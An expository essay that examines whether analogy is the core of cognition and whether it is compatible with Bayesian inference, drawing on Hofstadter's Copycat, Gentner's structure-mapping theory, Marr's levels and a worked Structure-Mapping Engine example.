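# Is Analogy the Core of Cognition, and Is It Compatible with Bayesian Inference?

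## Analogy, Bayes' rule and what compatibility could mean

Analogical reasoning and Bayesian inference are two of the main ways cognitive scientists describe human thinking. An analogy matches the relations in one situation to those in another, as when a student makes sense of electric current by picturing water in pipes. Bayesian inference means revising degrees of belief in light of evidence, using Bayes' rule from probability theory. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter holds that analogy is the core of cognition, while some Bayesian cognitive scientists hold that all thinking is probabilistic inference.

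Safron (2019), in *Bayesian Analogical Cybernetics*, argues that analogy and Bayesian inference are fully compatible, though they sound like rival answers to one question. Whether that is right depends heavily on what "compatible" means, because the word covers at least three claims that need very different evidence.

### Source, target and mapping

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Gentner and Forbus, 2025) uses two examples to show how someone who understands water flow can come to understand heat flow. In the first, a pipe joins a beaker of water to a small vial. The pressure is higher in the beaker, so water flows through the pipe into the vial. In the second, a metal bar joins a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube, and heat flows along the bar from the coffee to the ice.

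The water is the source, the familiar situation that the learner reasons from (Gentner and Forbus, like many researchers, call it the "base"). The heat is the target, the less familiar situation that the learner reasons about. A mapping is a set of correspondences between their parts: water corresponds to heat, the beaker to the coffee, the vial to the ice cube, the pipe to the bar, and pressure to temperature. The learner also knows that the difference in pressure causes the water to flow, a fact that has no counterpart yet in the target. Carrying it over to the target produces a candidate inference, that a difference in temperature causes heat to flow.

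An analogical inference is only a candidate because analogies can mislead. Water running into the vial makes the vial heavier, and a learner who carried that over to heat would expect an object to gain weight as it warms, but it gains none that a kitchen scale could detect. The entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the checks a reasoner has to make. The inference must be consistent with the mapping, it must not contradict what the reasoner already knows about the target, and if the reasoner has a goal, it should bear on that goal.

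This is an analogy, and not just a resemblance, because it depends on shared relations. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, compared a battery to a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be just as strong if the battery were square. Similarly, in the analogy "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", replacing 2 and 4 with 200 and 400 makes the numbers less alike but leaves the analogy just as good, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters.

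A mind or a program that draws analogies therefore needs structured representations, which record objects and the relations between them. The statement FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe) shows that water flows from the beaker to the vial because each position in it has a role, whereas a list of features such as "glass, wet, two vessels" leaves out the direction. Statements can also contain other statements. For example, "the pressure difference causes the flow" is a higher-order relation, a relation between relations. The learner carried this kind of fact over to the coffee and the ice.

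### Bayes' rule and generative models

Suppose the probability of rain on a summer morning is 0.2. Grey clouds appear on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. Someone sees grey clouds. How probable is rain now?

The probability of a hypothesis before the data is its prior, here 0.2. The probability of the data if the hypothesis is true is the likelihood: 0.9 for rain, 0.3 for a dry day. The probability of the hypothesis after the data is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

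$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *d* is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis under consideration. Likelihood times prior is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for rain and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for a dry day. The posterior for rain is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. The clouds have more than doubled the probability of rain, but a dry day is still more likely because the prior for a dry day was four times as high.

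That posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. If a falling barometer had the same two likelihoods as the clouds, and were independent of them given whether it rains, seeing it would raise the probability of rain from 0.43 to about 0.69. The entry on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds a nearby forest fire as a third hypothesis in a similar example. A fire accounts for a grey sky about as well as rain does, but its posterior is low because fires are rare and the rule multiplies prior by likelihood.

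Bayes' rule does not restrict what a hypothesis can be. In most current work, a hypothesis is all or part of a generative model, which is a probabilistic description of how observable events come about. Such a model often includes unobserved steps. For example, a person picks a goal and then acts on it. An onlooker sees only the action and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

The hypotheses can also be structured representations, which is why people take compatibility seriously. Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Kemp, in *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive learning and reasoning* (2006), describe induction as statistical inference over trees, causal networks and other graphs, which they treat as probabilistic versions of people's intuitive theories. A Bayesian can assign a prior to a relational hypothesis such as "a difference in temperature causes heat to flow". So describing analogy as a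 theory of relations and Bayesian inference as a theory of numbers doesn't settle whether they are compatible.

### Marr's three levels

Much of the confusion about what Bayesian theories claim concerns a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew. He explained it using a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982).

Marr's first level, the computational level, concerns what the machine does and why. The machine adds, and addition is the right operation because the bill should meet certain conditions. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition, so one can identify the operation from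 the shopper's problem without looking inside the machine.

The second level, the algorithmic, covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it uses to get from input to output. A cash register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry. It would need a different procedure for Roman numerals. The third level, implementation, covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's circuits. Marr's favourite example was a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, and that played tic-tac-toe using the standard procedure that cannot lose.

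The levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed a procedure by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes. When experiments on human perception showed that it was the wrong one, they replaced the procedure but kept their account of the problem. The experiments could show this because different procedures fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or given too little information.

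Bayesian cognitive scientists mostly place their claims at the computational level. The encyclopedia entry on Bayesian models concedes that people seem unlikely to compute Bayes' rule every time they face an inductive problem, and treats the models as accounts of what a rational agent should conclude. Theories of analogy tend to be about the algorithmic level, one level down. Gentner and Forbus, for example, describe stages of processing and have a program that runs through them. Theories that answer different questions rarely contradict each other, and this is probably the only reason for some of the apparent harmony between analogy and Bayes. However, Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), assign Bayesian models to the algorithmic level, as one class of methods for handling uncertainty.

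### Translation, shared task and shared mechanism

Safron asserts that analogical reasoning and Bayesian inference are compatible in all three senses: each can be described in terms of the other, they serve the same goals, and the same biology may underlie both.

**Translation** is the claim that any analogical inference can be rewritten as a Bayesian one. Supporting it takes mathematics, not experiments: one writes down hypotheses, a prior and likelihoods from which Bayes' rule yields the same conclusion as the analogy. The trouble is that this is nearly always possible. *On Experiments* (2025), a paper on decision theory, includes the complete class theorem, under which a rule for making decisions from data is admissible if and only if it is the Bayesian rule for some prior. A rule is admissible unless some other rule does at least as well whatever the truth turns out to be, and better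 in at least one case. This is a weak requirement. So, setting aside technical conditions that matter when there are infinitely many possible states of the world, any admissible way of drawing conclusions from analogies already has a Bayesian description, though its prior may be one that no person has ever held.

Showing that a process is formally equivalent to Bayesian inference may tell us little about the mind. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, showed that two rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information are equivalent to Bayesian inference in the limit of infinitely strong priors. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option without weighting them, while take-the-best uses only the most informative cue that separates the options. Someone who guesses which of two cities is larger by asking only whether one of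 them is a capital is, in this sense, a Bayesian. But the proof gives no reason to think that this person holds an infinitely strong prior or multiplies probabilities.

Translating an analogy into Bayesian terms is more interesting when the prior is set independently of the analogy, or when one prior covers a wide range of analogies. Safron also makes the claim in both directions, and the complete class theorem does not help support the direction from Bayes to analogy.

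**Shared task** is the stronger claim that analogy and Bayesian inference solve the same problem, so good analogies are the ones with high posterior probability. This claim could be false. To support it, researchers need to specify the problem, fix the prior and likelihoods without looking at the answers, and then check whether people's preferences among analogies follow the posterior.

An experiment on touch and sight by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, which Colombo and Seriès examine at length, is a model of how to do this. Subjects judged which of two ridges was taller, sometimes by touch alone, sometimes by sight alone and sometimes by both. From the variance of the judgments in the first two conditions, Ernst and Banks predicted the third. If the errors of the two senses are independent and bell-shaped, and no height is more probable than another beforehand, the best combined estimate weights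 each sense by the inverse of its variance, and the variance of the result is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{both}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{touch}}\;\sigma^2_{\text{sight}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{touch}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sight}}}$$

If touch has a variance of 4 and sight has a variance of 1, for example, sight gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, lower than that of either sense alone. Measured performance came very close to the prediction, which left little room for choosing a prior afterwards to fit the results.

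Work on reasoning offers less direct evidence of the same kind. Tenenbaum and colleagues found that a prior based on a family tree of species predicts people's judgments about which animals share a gene, but predicting their judgments about shared diseases requires a prior based on which species eat which. For example, people think grizzly bears are more likely to have a disease found in salmon than salmon are to have one found in grizzly bears. The subjects were adapting their inferences to the structure of the problem, as the shared-task claim requires, though they weren't drawing analogies in the strict sense.

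The evidence on analogy itself can be hard to interpret. The encyclopedia entry on analogy describes a study in which people had to build a persuasive argument from a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the new scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% retrieved and used it. When only the relations matched, 30% did. This might show that people are bad at retrieving useful analogies from memory. It might also show that they are sensibly relying on surface similarity, since situations that look alike often do share their relations. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how often that holds in ordinary life and predict how strongly people should then rely on surface similarity.

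**Shared mechanism** is the claim that one process in the mind or brain carries out both analogy and Bayesian inference. Success at a task can't establish this. Colombo and Seriès point out that the subjects who combined touch and sight so well could have used a look-up table or a regression, neither of which needs to represent probabilities. Evidence about mechanism has to come from details such as timing, characteristic errors and neural measurements.

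Gentner and Forbus describe an experiment in which Phillip Wolff and Gentner asked people to judge whether statements like "Some salesmen are bulldozers" made sense. With a deadline of 500 milliseconds, people rated the reversed version, "Some bulldozers are salesmen", as comprehensible as the original, though they already rejected scrambled sentences. By 1,600 milliseconds they strongly preferred the original. Gentner and Forbus conclude that people first align the two ideas symmetrically and only later project inferences from one to the other. A proposed Bayesian mechanism for analogy would have to reproduce that sequence, and a posterior probability alone does not specify the order or timing of the steps.

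In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), Xue and Rahnev propose testing whether people's mental procedures use Bayes' rule explicitly. In their proposed experiment, subjects would judge the tilt of a striped patch under four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast. The resulting 64 conditions would be enough to distinguish models that make the same predictions across a smaller set. The most tested area so far is people's confidence in what they perceive, where comparisons have favoured models that base confidence on the strength of the sensory evidence, without Bayes' rule. These findings concern perception, which is very different from analogy, and Xue and Rahnev call them preliminary.

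A shared mechanism need not compute Bayes' rule exactly. Shi, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*, showed that a memory of stored examples can approximate it. The examples represent the prior, since common events leave more traces. Weighting each example by how well it fits the present case serves as the likelihood. This looks much like being reminded of past situations, although analogy requires matching relations and this process doesn't. Calling such a process Bayesian also raises a philosophical worry. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, asks what it means for the mind to approximate one computation by executing another, and finds problems with each of three possible answers.

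Even if all three claims were true, analogy might still be a modest part of thinking. Safron takes the fit between the two frameworks as support for the view that analogy is the core of cognition, but if each can be rewritten as the other, the same argument puts probability at the core. The take-the-best heuristic also has a sound Bayesian translation, and nobody concludes from this that all thought is take-the-best. A mechanism shared by analogy and Bayesian inference could have many other uses, with analogy a late and occasional one. Showing that analogy is the core would require evidence that recognising a cat, following a proof or planning a route relies on matching relations between situations, and goes wrong when that matching fails.

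## Why Hofstadter places analogy at the core of thought

Hofstadter thinks analogy is "everything, or very nearly so", which covers far more than reasoning from water to heat. In *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*, a 2001 essay he republished in *Presidential Lectures*, he complains that cognitive scientists treat analogy as part of reasoning and problem-solving, which he thinks are themselves far from the centre of thought.

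He starts from recognition. Someone hears a low rumble and thinks "helicopter". Someone else reads about one group violently driving another out of a region and thinks "ethnic cleansing", a phrase that appears nowhere in the article. The reader could have heard the story on the radio or read it in Braille and had the same thought, so this recognition doesn't belong to sight, hearing or touch. Hofstadter calls it high-level perception, and he sees no sharp line between it and recognising a helicopter. The argument then runs as follows:

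1. No new instance of a category is identical to an earlier one, so recognising it requires an inexact match with something in memory.
2. Matching something in memory inexactly to something new is analogy-making.
3. A concept builds up through many such matches, so a concept is a bundle of analogies.
4. Thinking is movement from concept to concept, and each move is a further analogy.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which Hofstadter defends only briefly. He points out that recognition maps something new and something already stored onto each other, even though the two differ in countless ways, and asks, "How could anyone deny this?"

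### Shadows, chunks and remindings

His main illustration of the third step is the word "shadow". In the ordinary case, an object blocks light and leaves a dark patch behind it. The desert in Oregon just east of the Cascade mountains lies in their "rain shadow". The green circle under a tree after a snowfall could be called a "snow shadow", a much less common phrase but easy to understand. Hofstadter even finds a shadow in the births missing from a population for decades after a war, because the people who died had no more children. In each case something flows, something blocks it, and a region beyond the obstacle receives none of it. These are analogies in the strict sense, since births resemble light only in their role in that pattern.

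A young swimmer "in the shadow of her mother", who swam at the Olympics, is a looser case. Perhaps the mother blocks attention that would otherwise reach her daughter, but Hofstadter doesn't spell out the mapping. A man who is "out of the shadow of his cancer" fits even less easily. Hofstadter would accept this, because he thinks every concept has blurry edges and that analogies blur them.

The examples are good evidence that analogy stretches concepts, but weaker evidence that analogy is at work every time someone uses a concept. A person who notices the shadow of a tree on a lawn may not need analogies to rain, snow or Olympic mothers. Hofstadter nevertheless makes the stronger claim that every word or stock phrase, including "probably" and "Whatever!", is one side of an analogy that the speaker or listener is making at that moment.

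Concepts also grow by chunking, in which the mind combines small concepts into larger ones that it can treat as units. Experienced chess players can remember a position because they see a few groups of pieces with strategic meanings, while a beginner sees scattered pieces. Hofstadter speculates that babies likewise don't remember events later because their concepts are too small to frame a whole event. He suggests that chunking also explains why the years seem to speed up as we age, since an older person perceives a year in fewer, larger chunks. He admits that these are hunches and offers no experiments to support them.

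Some chunks are whole episodes with no name. Hofstadter once waited at the end of a long pier in the Danish village of Frederikssund, hoping that a friend arriving by train would spot him there, when he could have walked around the village until they met. About fifteen years later he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. After dozens of obvious attempts, he hoped for a word beginning with a silent "k". As he realised that this was going to fail too, he remembered the pier. The ordinary attempts corresponded to walking around the village and the silent "k" to waiting on the pier, and in both cases a romantic long shot was slowly failing.

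Hofstadter derives what he calls the central cognitive loop from remindings like this. A chunk moves from long-term memory into short-term memory, where the mind partly unpacks it. Perceiving the contents triggers further chunks by analogy, and the loop begins again. He distinguishes this from the old doctrine that ideas merely call up associated ideas, because his loop requires a separate working area where the mind unpacks and examines structures. In his account, goals bias the loop because people keep trying to see the world in terms of their favourite concepts, and look for another view when the result makes them uncomfortable.

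The pier is a real analogy, but it doesn't show how often such remindings occur. A memory that returns after fifteen years is striking partly because it is unusual, and most people in the film experiment made no use of a film that matched only in its relations. If thought relied mainly on matches like the pier, more of them should have used it. Hofstadter could reply that most of the loop's analogies are too small and quick to notice, but then anecdotes about the large ones give his claim little support.

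Hofstadter and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander expanded the thesis into a long book, *Surfaces and Essences* (2013). Its most useful addition is the point that categories let people infer what they cannot see. A person who sees a dog can infer that it has a stomach and a heart and that it might bite. The Brooklyn Rail's review of the book quotes Hofstadter and Sander as saying that people would be helpless without such inferences. This supports the second step better than inexact matching alone, because putting the animal in a category serves the same purpose as a candidate inference.

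The book also shows how fine the distinctions between categories can be. A gang member who reveals a planned crime has spilled the beans, while a couple who tell friends about a pregnancy earlier than they had agreed have let the cat out of the bag. Both phrases describe the unwelcome release of a secret, yet usually only one comes to mind. Few people could state the difference, but people seem to learn it from the many situations in which they have heard each phrase.

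### How Copycat builds a description while matching

Hofstadter's model of these processes is Copycat, a computer program that solves analogy problems about strings of letters. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) describes one such problem. If *aabc* changes to *aabd*, how should *ijkk* change "in the same way"?

The obvious rule is to replace the rightmost letter with the next one in the alphabet. Applied literally, it gives *ijkl*, which most people find crude because it splits up the two k's. Treating *kk* as a unit gives *ijll*, which many people are happy with. Others are bothered that this ignores the doubled *a*. If *aa* at the left of one string corresponds to *kk* at the right of the other, then *c* corresponds to *i*, and the second string should be read backwards. The alphabet then runs in reverse too, so *i* should change to the letter before it, which gives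 *hjkk*.

Copycat can reach *hjkk* because it starts with no fixed description of either string. It stores about sixty permanent concepts in a network called the Slipnet, where the length of a link represents how far apart two concepts are. It keeps the strings in a separate Workspace. At first, each letter is labelled only with its place in the alphabet, except that the end letters are also labelled "leftmost" and "rightmost". Small pieces of code called codelets then add structure. The program picks the next codelet at random, with a bias towards more promising ones.

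Some codelets join neighbouring letters with bonds. The two *k*'s tend to get a "sameness" bond quickly, while the "successor" bond between *i* and *j* takes longer, imitating how quickly people spot each relation. Bonded letters can become groups. Meanwhile, other codelets look for counterparts in the two strings and build bridges between them. A bridge from *aa* to *kk* is based partly on an identity, since each is a pair of identical letters, and partly on what Hofstadter and Mitchell call a slippage, from "leftmost" to "rightmost".

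That slippage activates the concept "opposite" in the Slipnet. "Opposite" labels both the link between left and right and the link between successor and predecessor, so both links shorten. "Successor" can then slip more easily into "predecessor", which makes the backwards reading of *ijkk* more likely. The match has changed how the program describes the string, which in turn changes the match. In the simpler problem, where *abc* changes to *abd* and the program has to change *ijk*, no doubled letters activate "opposite". Nearly everyone answers *ijl*, and the corresponding answer, *hjk*, would be bizarre.

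Two further devices keep the process under control. The first is "depth", a number given to each concept that reflects how far it is from direct perception. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than "a". Deep concepts stay active longer and resist slipping, because good analogies tend to preserve what is deep and let shallow features change. The second is "temperature", which measures how well organised the program's current structures are and controls how randomly the program behaves (*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*).

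### Whether recognition is analogy

Copycat is a good demonstration that making an analogy can involve something like perception. The core thesis requires the converse, that perception involves making analogies, and Copycat doesn't test this. The program never has to recognize a mark as a *k*, because its letters are already classified when it receives them. Two k's are also exactly the same type, so the premise that no two instances of a category are identical doesn't hold for Copycat's letters.

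The premise is plausible for dogs and shadows, but less so for categories with exact rules. A person can tell that 14 is even by dividing it by 2, without comparing it to other even numbers. Hofstadter's own essay contains a similar case. He discusses translations of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* and remarks that whether a stanza meets the formal requirements for rhyme and stress is a fairly objective matter, unlike its tone or imagery.

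Even if nearly all recognition requires inexact matching, it doesn't follow that recognition is analogy, because lists of features can match inexactly too. A program could store the typical weight, colour and shape of a mango and accept any fruit that comes close enough on all three. It would tolerate differences between instances, as Hofstadter requires, but it would represent no relations between parts and build no mapping. The psychologist Keith Holyoak makes this distinction in *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader about the book *The Human Edge*. Holyoak says that expecting a second mango to taste like the first relies on the two looking alike, whereas analogy relies on similar relations.

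Hofstadter's view also risks a regress. To match a snow shadow to an ordinary one, a person has to recognise that the tree blocks the snow and that an object blocks the light. These are both instances of blocking, but they aren't identical. If recognising them takes a further analogy, that analogy will need shared relations of its own, and so on. At some point the mind must detect a relation without drawing an analogy. Copycat stops the regress with built-in concepts such as sameness and successorship. A brain might stop it with innate or trained detectors, but then analogy wouldn't account for all recognition.

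The best support for Hofstadter's second step comes from the research programme he criticises most. In *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, Gentner and Markman (1997) propose that people use the same process, aligning structured representations, to draw analogies and to judge ordinary similarity. If they are right, comparing two dogs is more like comparing an atom to the solar system than it seems. But their claim is about cases where people are comparing things, such as when they are asked how two pictures are alike. Hofstadter needs to show that someone who glances at a dog and thinks "dog" has also compared it, part by part, with something.

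Hofstadter can save the argument by using "analogy" for any inexact match between old and new. The thesis is then close to true, but it is much weaker and easy to reconcile with Bayesian inference. Even the memory of stored examples that approximates Bayes' rule would count as analogy, though it matches no relations. In the strict sense of analogy, the thesis is a bold claim, and the argument for it has a gap at the second step.

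### The dispute over high-level perception

The same question about where perception ends led to a long dispute over how to model analogy. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticized programs that start from handwritten descriptions. These included the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program from Gentner and Forbus's group that finds the best mapping between two such descriptions. Chalmers and colleagues argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition "even in principle", so nobody could defend such a program by supposing that another module will one day supply the descriptions.

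Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that describing analogy as high-level perception was an attractive metaphor but too vague to be a technical proposal. Copycat's input is a set of statements about letters, not images, and it could not detect that "b" and "p" are alike when flipped. Two processes can also be separable even if they interact closely. The lungs and the heart depend on each other completely, but physiologists have learned a great deal by studying breathing and circulation separately. Mitchell's own analysis of Copycat separates the parts that build representations from the parts that compare them.

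Forbus and colleagues also accused their critics of getting the facts wrong. Chalmers and colleagues had written that SME worked only on small descriptions with the relevant information already picked out. Forbus and colleagues replied that the descriptions usually also contained irrelevant facts and misleading matches, and that in some projects other programs had written the descriptions. Their main counterexample was PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses SME as one component.

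In one run, PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat to explain the change, so it searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found a case in which a flow of liquid evened out two pressures. SME matched the two behaviours, and PHINEAS used the correspondences to propose a new process, in effect heat flow. It filled in missing details, such as what the heat flows through, by further matching and by using background knowledge, for example that an object immersed in a liquid is in contact with it. Finally, it simulated the new theory to check that it explained the original observation. The descriptions in one of PHINEAS's heat problems contained 88 relations, while Copycat's description of the *ijk* problem contained 15.

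Hofstadter argues that people do the hard part before programs of this kind start running. Forbus and colleagues quote his remark that such work shrinks each real situation into "a tiny, frozen caricature of itself". In the water and heat example, SME would find the same mapping if a programmer replaced every word in the two descriptions with a meaningless code, as long as the same word always got the same code. The program has no understanding of heat, and whoever wrote FLOW in both descriptions had already seen what the two situations had in common. Forbus and colleagues accept that the complaint about thin content is fair for some of their examples. The objection is harder to apply to PHINEAS, which started without a concept of heat flow. But people had designed its initial vocabulary for changing quantities to cover both pressures and temperatures.

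The complaint also applies to Copycat. Hofstadter and Mitchell chose which concepts can slip into which, and they say they gave certain concepts high depth because they had seen them matter in many situations. Forbus and colleagues suggest a problem that shows the limitation. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to? The natural answer is "Mercury, Venus, Mars", because distance from the sun plays the role of alphabetical order. SME could find this answer from separate descriptions of the letters and the planets, provided that both used the same "greater than" relation, whereas Copycat would need someone to have linked the two orderings in advance.

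Forbus and colleagues have the better argument on whether matching can be studied separately, since PHINEAS alternates between matching and building descriptions but keeps them in different modules. Hofstadter is right that choosing the description is often most of the work of making an analogy. Both sides agree that a comparison can change how people see the things compared. Forbus and colleagues cite an experiment in which people listed what an ambiguous figure had in common with a second figure. People said the ambiguous figure had three or four prongs, depending on how many the second figure had.

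The two groups also disagree about evidence. Hofstadter thought researchers could judge a program like Copycat by casually asking a few friends which answers seem obvious and which seem elegant. Forbus and colleagues objected that this method makes it hard for researchers to find out when they are wrong, and that people can't observe all of their own mental processes. The objection applies more strongly to the 2001 essay, where nearly all the evidence consists of phrases and memories that Hofstadter selected himself.

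### Weaker versions of the thesis

Someone can consider analogy extremely important without believing that all thought is analogy. Gentner's group gives it a central role in learning. By comparing two cases, a person can find an abstract pattern that both share, draw new inferences about one of them, or find a better way to describe them. Copycat models none of this learning, because it keeps nothing from one run to the next. Gentner's thesis could also be true even if people recognise most chairs, dogs and letters by simpler means.

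In *The Human Edge* (2025), Holyoak makes the still narrower claim that analogy is one of three capacities that set humans apart, along with language and the understanding of other minds. The three support one another, but each depends on distinct neural pathways. Holyoak attributes analogy to a "Late System" for thinking about relations in any domain, which appears around age three and seems unique to humans. Infants and other animals rely on older "Early Systems", each suited to a limited range of problems.

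This conflicts with Hofstadter's view that babies already make analogies, though with very few categories. If Holyoak is right, a one-year-old who recognises a dog hasn't drawn an analogy, and damage to the Late System should impair analogy-making but leave much everyday recognition intact. The same damage should impair recognition too if Hofstadter is right in the strict sense.

Hofstadter concedes that his view may be "overly ambitious" and even "somewhat wrong". He says many good ideas claim too much at first and turn out to be slightly less grand than their proponents thought. If he limited his claim to cases that clearly depend on relations, such as the snow shadow and the pier, Gentner and Holyoak would have little left to dispute.

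## How structure mapping finds an analogy

Gentner's structure-mapping theory is the most precise account of how people match relations, and it contains no probabilities. A translation of analogy into Bayesian inference has to favour the same mappings as the theory and carry over the same new facts, at least where experiments support the theory.

### Four constraints on a mapping

Two relations match only if they are identical, so GREATER can match GREATER but not CAUSE. Gentner insisted on this to avoid a regress in which the similarity of two relations would depend on the similarity of their components, and so on. She avoids it by assuming that similar relations share some identical components. Much the same regress threatens Hofstadter's view.

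A mapping must also be one-to-one, so each item in the source has at most one counterpart in the target, and vice versa. And if two statements match, their parts must match in the same positions. Gentner's group calls this parallel connectivity, and Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write it as

$$\text{Map}(R(x_1, x_2)) = R'(y_1, y_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Map}(x_1) = y_1 \,\wedge\, \text{Map}(x_2) = y_2$$

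where *R* is a relation in the source and *R′* its match in the target. The two rules are there to keep inferences well defined. If water corresponded to both heat and coffee, nobody would know which to substitute when carrying over a fact about water.

The fourth constraint, systematicity, is a preference and not a strict rule. It favours mappings that match connected systems of relations over isolated matches. Gentner's example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but people carry over only the difference in mass to the nucleus and the electron. Unlike temperature, mass belongs to a system that also includes attraction, distance and orbit, so changing one of these changes the others.

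None of the constraints depends on what the statements are about. Gentner considered giving priority to causal knowledge, but thought this would limit the scope of analogy unreasonably. In their reply to Hofstadter's group, Forbus and colleagues place the theory's constraints at Marr's computational level, because each one serves a purpose, such as making inferences useful. Although the program based on the theory is an algorithm, the theory itself is partly an account of what makes an analogy good, so it could be incompatible with a Bayesian account of the same thing.

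### Matching water flow to heat flow

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, ran the theory's program, SME, on simplified descriptions of the beaker and the coffee:

| Water flow (source) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe) | FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube, bar) |
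| CAUSE(GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)), FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe)) | |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | |
| LIQUID(water) | LIQUID(coffee) |
| FLAT-TOP(water) | FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

The heat description lacks a CAUSE statement, which the analogy should supply. The last three rows of the water description are distractions.

SME first finds local matches without checking whether they fit together. It pairs every two statements that have the same relation or attribute, then pairs whatever occupies the same position inside them. Quantities such as PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE don't have to be identical to match, as long as the statements containing them match. This produces 14 distinct local matches. SME then groups them into clusters called kernels. Each kernel consists of one top-level match and everything beneath it, so a correspondence such as beaker → coffee can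 belong to several kernels.

| Cluster | Local matches, with scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | GREATER → GREATER (0.65); PRESSURE(beaker) → TEMPERATURE(coffee) (0.712); PRESSURE(vial) → TEMPERATURE(ice cube) (0.712); beaker → coffee (0.932); vial → ice cube (0.932) | 3.94 |
| Diameter | GREATER → GREATER (0.65); DIAMETER(beaker) → TEMPERATURE(coffee) (0.712); DIAMETER(vial) → TEMPERATURE(ice cube) (0.712); beaker → coffee (0.932); vial → ice cube (0.932) | 3.94 |
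| Flow | FLOW → FLOW (0.79); beaker → coffee (0.932); vial → ice cube (0.932); water → heat (0.632); pipe → bar (0.632) | 3.92 |
| Liquid | LIQUID → LIQUID (0.79); water → coffee (0.865) | 1.65 |
| Flat top | FLAT-TOP → FLAT-TOP (0.79); water → coffee (0.865) | 1.65 |

The scores come from a few fixed rules. Each rule that applies to a match contributes an amount of evidence *e*, and SME combines the amounts into a score *s*:

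$$s = 1 - (1 - e_1)(1 - e_2)\cdots(1 - e_n)$$

The match between the two GREATER statements about pressure and temperature gets 0.5 for having the same relation and 0.3 for having the same depth of nesting, which combine to give 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65. Every match then passes 80% of its score down to the matches between its parts, so the match between PRESSURE(beaker) and TEMPERATURE(coffee) receives 0.52. It also gets 0.4 because the objects inside could match, and the two combine to give 0.712. The match between beaker and coffee receives evidence from three matches above it and scores 0.932. Objects under a lot of matching structure therefore get high scores, so the program favours systematicity without inspecting a whole system.

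The 1989 program then built every consistent combination of clusters, and the number of steps this takes can grow factorially. Later work proved that the general problem is computationally hard. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes the current version, which merges clusters greedily. It starts with the best cluster, adds the next best one that is consistent with it, and repeats this until no more fit. An early version of this greedy method found the same best mapping as the exhaustive search in 52 of 56 test comparisons.

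Before the main merge, the current version joins clusters that fall under the same statement in the source. The pressure and flow clusters both fall under CAUSE, so they join first. Their combined score is 5.99, with shared objects counted once. The diameter cluster can't be added, because the temperature of the coffee already corresponds to the pressure in the beaker. The liquid and flat-top clusters can't be added either, because they match water to coffee, and water already corresponds to heat.

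SME now looks for statements in the source that have no match but contain parts that do. CAUSE is one. Substituting the corresponding items gives the candidate inference:

CAUSE(GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube, bar))

If the target had no FLOW statement, SME would still make an inference, but it would have to create placeholders for whatever corresponded to the water and the pipe. Forbus and colleagues compare this to how scientists once proposed caloric, a substance that does not exist, based on the analogy between heat and water.

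### The mappings that lose

The easiest rival to dismiss maps water to coffee because both are liquids with flat tops. It scores 2.44 and has no candidate inferences.

The diameter mapping also lost. It matches the beaker being wider than the vial with the coffee being hotter than the ice cube, and the 1989 program gave it 3.94. That score is low only because the flow cluster had already joined the pressure cluster. Flow is equally consistent with diameter, and if those two had joined, the rules above would have given them 5.99 as well. The CAUSE statement adds no points because it has no counterpart in the heat description and the score ignores candidate inferences.

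In the standard example of systematicity, the program prefers the causal mapping because of the order in which it merges clusters; the match scores alone would leave a tie. A Bayesian translation based only on those scores would therefore miss the preference that the example is meant to illustrate.

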